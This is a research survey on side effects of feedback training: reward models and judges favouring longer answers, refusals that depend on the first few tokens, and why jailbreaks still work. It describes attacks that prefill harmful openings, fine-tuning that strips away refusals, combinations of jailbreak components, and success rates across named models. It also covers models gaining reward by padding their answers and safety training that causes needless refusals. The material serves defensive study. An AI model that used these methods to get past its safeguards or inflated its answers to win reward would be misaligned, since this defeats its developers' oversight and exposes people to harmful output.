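A developer who notices that a model has grown wordier may still keep it if it scores well. Language models do much of the scoring, and some of them tend to score longer answers higher, as reward models do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's choices differed from those of human raters on 419 pairs of answers, and in 248 of these it chose the longer answer when people preferred the concise one.

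Results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, show how much a preference for long answers can distort a ranking. When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to write detailed, relevant and logical answers, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70%, although the model had not changed. The same instruction raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 15% to 30%.

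A later version of AlpacaEval fits a regression to the judge's choices, with a term for the difference in length, then removes that term to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Hu and colleagues instead proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. When they applied this to the Tülu 2 models, DPO still improved the win rate, but by less than on the ordinary benchmark, so length explained only part of DPO's apparent benefit.

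Human voters need a similar adjustment. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena describes adding length to that formula as if it were another competitor with its own score:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in length)

Arena estimates c from the votes, together with the models' strengths, and includes similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. When LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, applied the adjustment to hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with a version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

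Adjusting scores for length can overcorrect. The regression doesn't separate useful extra words from padding, so if better models write more because hard questions need longer answers, the adjusted ranking underrates them. An adjusted score also compares models at equal length, whereas users receive answers at whatever length the model produces.

### Taking length out of the reward

Developers can also correct the reward itself. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a second component alongside the main reward model to absorb the length bias, so that the main model could learn what people wanted. Chen and colleagues applied the same idea more simply. Their reward model gives each answer a quality score and a length score, and training fits the sum of the two to the human comparisons. Extra terms in the training objective push the length score to correlate with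 length and the quality score not to. They discard the length score during reinforcement learning.

The correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study with eight students, the raters preferred models trained on the quality score to models that wrote answers of similar length but were trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty.

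Their other figures suggest that much of the bias survived.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality score only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, these accuracies imply that the ordinary model chose it in about 78% and the corrected model in about 73%, still more often than people did. The training objective measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, which can be zero even if the model usually prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

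Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar problem with a correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and on school mathematics all five favoured longer ones.

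The most obvious correction is to charge the model for every token. DPO can include such a penalty too, as in the length-controlled version that Google DeepMind researchers list among earlier remedies. If the objective subtracts α times an answer's length from its reward, the formula for the reward gap becomes

r(A) − r(B) = β × (difference in log(π/π₀)) + α × (difference in length)

The last term accounts for some of the raters' preference for longer answers, so the model's own probabilities don't have to.

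Length penalties can also cause other problems. Singhal and colleagues found that training with one did not raise the reward on WebGPT or Stack. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of different strengths, and the average answer fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. The confidence the model stated in words rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither figure. Hedges add tokens, so a length penalty further rewards leaving them out. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, but it shows why a shorter average answer is not enough to show that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind and found none that reported enough side effects to rule out such a trade-off.

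Balancing the training data by length gave the best single result in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. They discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, the trained model then wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing helps if the comparisons contain something besides length that the reward model can learn.

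### Do current models still show the bias?

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and favor short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer, which averaged about 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. The oldest model did little better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

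Training with a reward model that favours length still makes responses much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on a benchmark of difficult requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens while still raising the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the measured improvement did not require longer responses.

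In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, and counted how many characters each of 76 finished chatbots wrote beyond that answer. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added its diameter and other facts. The count excludes any reasoning before the answer that users see.

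GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the least excess text overall, typically 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. The test ended before the current flagship models came out. It also doesn't compare models before and after feedback training, so it can't show what caused the extra text. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the family behind the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, so training on human feedback doesn't necessarily produce a wordy model.

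### Long reasoning has a different cause

Models that reason in writing before they answer can produce thousands of tokens, but a preference for long answers may not be the reason. In training on mathematics, a program checks only the final answer, so longer working increases the reward only if it makes that answer correct more often. The program doesn't penalize wasted steps either, so useless text can survive alongside useful text.

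*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a remedy for easier problems. When there are several correct solutions to the same problem, the shorter ones receive a slightly higher reward. Responses became much shorter while accuracy hardly changed, so some of the reasoning had been unnecessary. These solutions are easier to compare than essays because the checker has already confirmed that they are all correct.

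The two causes can also occur together. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports training a reasoning model with language models as judges for tasks that a program could not check. These judges favoured longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Tests and corrections before training often failed to prevent this, so the developers monitored output length during training and recalibrated the judges whenever the model began to gain reward by writing more.

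## Why did refusals come to depend on the first few words of an answer?

When feedback training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, most of the change is in the first few words of its answers. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the request and everything it has written so far. Text that begins "I cannot" usually goes on to decline, so a model that has learned to predict text will usually do the same after writing those words. Training can therefore turn a whole reply into a refusal by changing only its opening.

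In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a trained version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Refusals are shallow if training to refuse has changed almost nothing beyond these first tokens. A model with shallow refusals looks safe in ordinary tests but often answers the harmful request if its reply begins differently.

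### What training changes at each position

If safety depends mostly on the first few words of an answer, a base model should become much safer when someone else writes those words. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting base models' replies with a few words of refusal and letting the models continue. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the result harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
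|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the trained versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. The longest opening made the base models about as safe as the trained ones, but with the shorter openings the base models were still clearly less safe. The judge assessed only whether replies were harmful, so the test does not show that base models write good refusals.

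The researchers also fed the same harmful answers to the trained and base models and measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for each next token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

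The two models differ less at later positions, so a trained model that has begun a harmful answer should tend to continue it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful text 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57%. The model still avoided harm in 43% of the 40-token cases, so the training had some effect beyond the opening.

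### Later fine-tuning can undo a refusal

Customers often fine-tune chat models, and this can quickly remove the models' refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a small set of harmful answers. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of an answer.

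Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. After fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 23.4% of the time. Gemma's rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the damage depends on the model.

If the first tokens matter most, protecting them should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this with a new fine-tuning objective that multiplies the usual adjustment for each token by

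2 / (1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original chat model gave the token, and p_new is its probability now. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore change the body of an answer much more freely than its opening.

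After fine-tuning on the harmful answers with this objective, Llama 2 gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. Llama 2 learned to summarize conversations almost as well as before, but its accuracy on school mathematics reached only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method can protect models that customers fine-tune through a company's service, but not models whose weights are public, because anyone with the weights can choose a different objective.

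### Why training stops at the opening

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens in the example. Suppose a base model begins a refusal 2% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the opening is a single token and that 20 more tokens follow, each with a probability of 99% once the refusal has begun.

| Part of the refusal | Loss before training | Loss once the opening has a probability of 98% |
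|---|---|---|
| Opening | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 20 later tokens | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.11 | 0.22 |

Raising the probability of the opening token alone removes 95% of the loss. The later tokens also get very little signal from the start of training, because training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.98 for the opening token and 0.01 for each later one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, proved a general version of this argument for SFT and DPO. Their proof assumes that the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, however, token probability rose steeply after the first few tokens and then settled at around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary prose, where there are many ways to say the same thing.

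A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so 20 of them have a total loss of 13.9, far more than the opening. The model therefore still has plenty to learn from SFT on real refusals after the opening, but most of that is how the example refusals are worded. It does not learn what to do if a harmful answer has already begun, because none of the examples begin that way.

Qi and colleagues mainly attribute this dependence to a lack of training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. People who write example answers put the refusal at the start, since hardly anyone would naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost no chance to penalize what comes after one.

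Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, worked out the reinforcement learning case mathematically. The training signal at each position depends on how much the choice of token changes the expected harm of the finished answer. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the signal is zero. Young measures a position's influence by its "harm information", the part of the variance in harm that the token at that position accounts for.

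Suppose a model begins a harmful answer half the time and abandons only 1% of those answers partway through. If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the opening has harm information of 0.245, and the later choice to continue or stop has 0.005. If training cuts harmful openings to 2%, the harm information of the later choice falls to 0.0002. Young shows that the training signal can be no larger than a multiple of the square root of the harm information, so the model has little opportunity to learn to stop a harmful answer it has begun.

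Young concludes from this that standard training cannot produce deep refusals, however well developers carry it out. That is strictly true only if the first tokens determine whether an answer is harmful. If a model often started a harmful answer and then stopped, it would receive a useful training signal at later positions. But ordinary training soon makes harmful starts rare, so the conclusion is probably close to right in practice.

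DPO is harder to explain this way, because it does show the model harmful answers, as the rejected half of each pair, and so could lower the probability of harmful text at every position. Lyu and colleagues argue that the signal is still weak where the base model is confident, but their own measurement of about 0.5 weakens that argument.

### Teaching a model to recover

If the problem is missing examples, developers can add them. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 sets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the reply was an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before switching abruptly to the refusal. They also mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep the model helpful.

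The table gives the rate of harmful replies from Llama 2 7B Chat before and after this recovery training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for inputs that defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Recovery training hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, went from 46.3 to 46.6, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped least against the automated search, which suggests that shallow refusals are only one reason jailbreaks work. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

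Young's analysis explains why such examples help. If an objective rewards switching from a harmful start to a refusal, it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of switching. For example, if the base model would switch 1% of the time and the objective adds 5, the trained model switches 60% of the time. A reward shifts probabilities in the same way in the solution to the RLHF objective.

Bach and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They argue that training affects later tokens less because of their position. In their account, early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive adjustments from many parts of the loss, while later tokens depend on long contexts that dilute the signal. They say this holds for SFT, RLHF and DPO. But recovery training uses the ordinary SFT loss, and with only a few hundred examples it still changes what happens after 40 harmful tokens. Training can evidently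 change behavior at later positions when the examples cover them, so missing examples probably matter more than a weak signal.

Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished learning by finding "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the trained model does. These were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Near the start of a reply there were about 45 of them in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones, and after 15 tokens about 35 and 25. Their presence alone proves little, because probabilities add up to one, so if two models differ, each must assign a higher probability than the other to some tokens.

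Their remedy lowers the scores of these tokens during further training. It reduced the rate of harmful replies after a harmful opening from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. On Llama 2, it did about as well as recovery training, with a rate of 0.5% compared with 0.8% for recovery training.

### Does the deeper training hold up?

Recovery training becomes less effective as the harmful opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had models continue harmful text up to thousands of tokens long. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary chat version almost never refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that resisted short harmful openings better than most, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

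The protection was also fragile. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate from 90% to 10% when answers began with 100 harmful tokens.

Lyu and colleagues also tested replies in which harmful text appears after a refusal has begun. A long refusal gave surprisingly little protection, because the model tended to continue whatever came last. The table shows harmful replies from Llama 2 7B Chat after three kinds of further training, with 50 tokens of harmful text in each test.

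| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text after a refusal has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from any position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on more ordinary refusals did not solve the problem at the start or in the middle of a reply. Models that learned to recover from a bad start were only partly able to recover in the middle, where training on harmful text at varied positions worked much better. A model therefore needs examples of changing course throughout an answer, not just longer refusals.

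*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the order of training can also change how strongly it affects later tokens. In unsafe answers, the baseline method made a typical token at positions 20 to 100 about 27 times less likely, while training in stages made it about 8,000 times less likely. So ordinary training does not always leave later positions almost untouched, and the size of the effect depends on the method.

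### Models can detect harm and still continue

A model that continues a harmful answer may still encode that the answer is harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations. It worked best when they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there. The classifier then separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families.

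Using the classifier as an alarm stopped nearly all harmful answers, even after 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms on harmless requests. On Gemma 2, it still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, though the same fine-tuning had erased the effect of recovery training much earlier. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is available but doesn't show that the model uses it to choose its next word.

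*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) finds a similar split inside the network. Post-training strengthened the parts that produce refusals but did not consistently make harmfulness easier to detect from the model's activations. Those parts contributed most strongly to refusal at the start of the answer.

Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that models learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones only as a by-product of learning to refuse, and that other training goals dilute this signal. They add a separate classification task and feed its result into the model's attention and its choice of tokens. When needed, the model repeats the check on the request and its unfinished answer, with less than 20% overhead. Li and Kim report that this method resists attacks better than recovery training does.

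Other researchers accept that the start of an answer has special influence and try to use it. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) has the model produce a learned token that sets off its refusal behaviour. *ShallowDefend* (2026) replaces the usual refusal phrase with a written assessment and a decision. In that model, the effect of training is largest around the decision and fades afterwards.

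### Models that reason before answering

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that four open reasoning models rarely reversed an initial leaning toward refusing or answering, even though written reasoning should give a model time to correct a bad start. A classifier could predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning, although the first word itself predicted almost nothing. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time.

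They then cut the reasoning off at different points and had each model answer eight times from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts changed direction at least once, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards an answer, but 71% to 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the outcome.

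Deciding early is reasonable when a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless, but reasoning did not improve these models' decisions overall. Turning it on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The models were of moderate size, so larger ones may behave differently.

These results also differ slightly from the pattern in ordinary chat models. The refusal is predictable from the model's state after it has read the request, before it has written anything that could commit it to refusing. The later text mostly follows that early tendency, much as the rest of a refusal follows "I cannot".

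*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests when they reasoned for up to 4,096 tokens than when they did not reason. Extra safety training often reduces harm but also causes needless refusals. In Ri and colleagues' tests, one method cut Qwen3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%.

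*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to make the safety decision before they reason, and reports a better balance, though the models still refuse some harmless requests. Bach and colleagues got a more hopeful result for reasoning itself. After their training, Qwen3 8B recovered from a harmful opening in 321 of 384 cases, up from 15, and wrote out reasoning about safety in 196 of those 321. Ri and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that the written reasoning caused all of these recoveries.

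### Human feedback or short refusals?

The idea that alignment training works mostly on the surface predates these measurements. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with people. They had fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples and found that it made a capable assistant. This was good news for developers because it meant that a little training could achieve a lot.

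Qi and colleagues' test with refusal openings fits the hypothesis, since the base models could already continue a refusal. Li and Kim propose a safety-specific version, in which models learn to sort requests into two classes but can't maintain that decision at every step. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* treats how superficial alignment is as a question of degree. It isolates the part of alignment that only restyles the model's choice of tokens, so that researchers can compare a model with only this part to a fully aligned one.

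Human judgements contribute to the pattern. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones in preference data are often in the early tokens. A reward model or a model trained with DPO can therefore learn much of what the raters preferred while making little use of the end of an answer.

But this pattern can arise without human feedback. SFT on refusals alone does not train a model to recover from a bad start, whether people or another model wrote the refusals. Young's argument applies equally whether the reward comes from human raters, a reward model or an automatic classifier, because it rests on the opening nearly deciding the score. Developers could replace every rater with a perfect detector of harm and still get shallow refusals, unless they also trained the model on answers that had started badly.

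## Why can users still get a trained model to drop its refusals?

Shallow refusals explain only some jailbreaks. Recovery training only halved the success rate of an automated search for jailbreaks against Llama 2. Many jailbreaks change the request or its context so that the model never starts to refuse.

### Conflicting goals and missing examples

Most explanations start from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

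Developers train the same model to be helpful and harmless, so the two objectives compete. Training penalizes the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it learns to follow instructions that look harmless. When a harmful request comes with such instructions, following them can make the model less likely to refuse.

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a small change in reward can determine whether training makes a model less or more likely to comply with a harmful request. Suppose that complying earns a reward 0.5 lower than refusing does. With β at 0.1, training divides the odds of complying by about 150. If another version of the request makes complying seem more helpful or less harmful, so that its reward is 0.1 higher than that of refusing, training instead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The 0.6 difference in reward changes the effect on the odds by a factor of about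 400.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model understands a request that its refusal training did not cover. Pretraining includes a wide range of languages, formats and styles, while refusal training uses far fewer examples. A model may therefore learn to refuse only requests that resemble those examples, even though it can read and answer many others. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation from attacks that combine several techniques the model can resist individually.

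What happens to jailbreaks after they become public also fits this explanation. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers quickly block widely shared ones, but found that the underlying ideas often still worked on some models in a new form. If developers had taught those models to recognize harmful requests in general, new wording should have made less difference.

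A prompt may get a model to drop its refusals by making helping seem more valuable, or by differing from anything in the refusal examples. Both explanations are still hypotheses. According to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers do not yet understand well why particular attacks succeed. The two causes are also hard to separate, since an unusual scenario can involve both.

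Like shallow refusals, both causes could arise without human raters.

### Learning from the prompt

*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) argues that language models are vulnerable because of the same ability that makes them useful, in-context learning. This is the ability to learn a task from the prompt without any change to the model's weights. For example, if a prompt contains several English sentences with French translations and then a new English sentence, the model will translate the new one.

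Research on small models suggests that in-context learning resembles training. As the network processes the examples in a prompt, it seems to fit an internal objective to them, much as ordinary training fits the weights to data. A prompt would then act like a brief, temporary round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removes refusals easily. In one experiment that Millière cites, researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful questions and answers, after which it gave harmful answers to over 99% of new test questions. He infers that a prompt should be able to undo safety training too, and points to a study in which a few examples in the prompt were enough to do so.

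Millière offers a more tentative explanation for the many jailbreaks that contain only instructions, with no examples to learn from. Pretraining may teach a model to sort writers into types, each with a typical style and attitude to harm, and a prompt can then bring out a type that would not refuse. He also cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a model infers from its prompt, while the abilities it learned in pretraining, including harmful ones, remain.

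The same problem affects system prompts, the standing instructions that developers place before a user's message. They work because the model adapts to whatever is in its context, so the user's message can also change its behavior. Longer contexts have room for both fuller instructions from developers and longer attacks.

Millière concludes that it is inherently difficult to make models resist such attacks without severely reducing their usefulness. His evidence shows that prompts can undo safety training, but it is weaker on whether this is unavoidable. He acknowledges that the work comparing in-context learning with training relies mostly on toy models and simplifying assumptions. Recovery training also made Llama 2 much less likely to continue a harmful opening, with little loss of general ability. A model could in principle keep learning translation from its prompt while ignoring examples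 of harmful answers, but developers would have to train this distinction across far more kinds of prompt than they can collect.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

According to a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023), if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. Training that makes harmful answers rare without removing them would therefore always leave the model open to attack.

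RLHF with a KL penalty leaves a model in this position, because in the exact solution no answer's probability falls to zero.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad source begins with a small share of the mixture, and each sentence of the prompt changes that share according to Bayes' rule:

new odds of the bad source = old odds × (probability of the sentence under the bad source / its probability under the good source)

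Suppose the bad source starts with a share of 1 in 1,000, and the bad source is twice as likely as the good source to produce each sentence in the prompt. Ten sentences multiply its odds by 1,024, which brings its share to about half. After 20 sentences, its share is 99.9%. If better training had cut the starting share a thousandfold, to one in a million, an attacker would need only about ten more sentences to reach half.

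This result depends on the strong assumption that the two sources stay fixed and distinguishable, so that training changes only their shares. A real network might learn to treat a prompt full of harmful text as a reason to refuse, and the arithmetic would then no longer apply. Wolf and colleagues limit the proof to their framework.

The theorem also does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a suitable prompt, or whether the prompt would fit in the model's context. It covers only the model, so a separate program that blocks the prompt or the answer might still offer protection. The theorem could therefore hold for a system that is still too hard for most people to break.

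### How much effort a bypass takes

The best-protected systems have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Government testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the earlier model, but more than seven hours and a new technique to break the later one.

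Jailbreaks still worked on both models, as they did on every other system the institute had tested by then. The jailbroken answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. The institute found much less progress at some companies and in other areas of misuse.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested four leading models against attacks built from 67 known components. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had assembled. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The table also gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. For the two strongest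 models, it shows the lower bound from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6% of random combinations succeeded, compared with 77% of those the experts chose. The experts mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had found. For the two stronger models, zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

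Two systems withstood this test, but Timm and colleagues excluded a powerful kind of attack, in which the attacker repeatedly queries a model and adjusts to its responses. The UK institute's experts had been free to develop new attacks, so FAR.AI's result does not show that the two systems would have withstood the institute's testing.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got worse results than FAR.AI for all four companies. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests in which investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce attack plans that GAO judged feasible. They needed less than 12 hours for each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's findings, because GAO tested earlier, in the spring, and needed only one successful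 plan, whereas FAR.AI required a method that worked on most requests in an area.

Users can get past a model's refusals even when each attempt is unlikely to work, because they can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a public contest from November 2026 in which people attacked 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about six attempts on Nemotron and 231 on GPT-6.1 Terra. Real attackers may need fewer because they learn from their failures, although a developer may ban someone who keeps trying.

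Attack success rates also vary among newer flagship models. In Gray Swan's own tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Cisco had tested 15 models on similar requests and found success rates from 8% to 88%. These percentages aren't comparable across studies because the attacks and definitions of success differ.

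They also count every success equally, though some jailbreaks matter far more than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks much as security experts grade software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the criteria as how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

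### Filters outside the model

Developers can also protect a chatbot without changing the language model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, separates changes to the model, such as post-training, from measures around it, such as monitoring and access control. Monitoring often relies on classifiers, separate models that check the user's request, the answer or both, and block what they flag as harmful.

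A classifier avoids some of the problems that make refusals fragile. Its only task is to detect harm, so it does not have to weigh harm against helpfulness. A classifier that reads the answer can recognize dangerous instructions even when the request was disguised. An attacker has to get past both the model and the classifier in the same conversation. Developers can also update a classifier against a new attack without retraining the main model.

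The UK institute credits the recent gains to several changes, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It does not say how much each contributed, but defenses outside the model, such as monitoring, seem to matter a lot. Progress has been greatest for biological misuse, and some monitoring models cover only a specific category such as this one. Progress has been slow for open-weight models, whose users can switch off any monitoring. Safety training may explain part of this pattern, because companies probably also do more of it in the areas they monitor most closely. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so better understanding does not seem to bring resistance automatically.

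A model with no safeguards beyond its own training can be very easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the area. One public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

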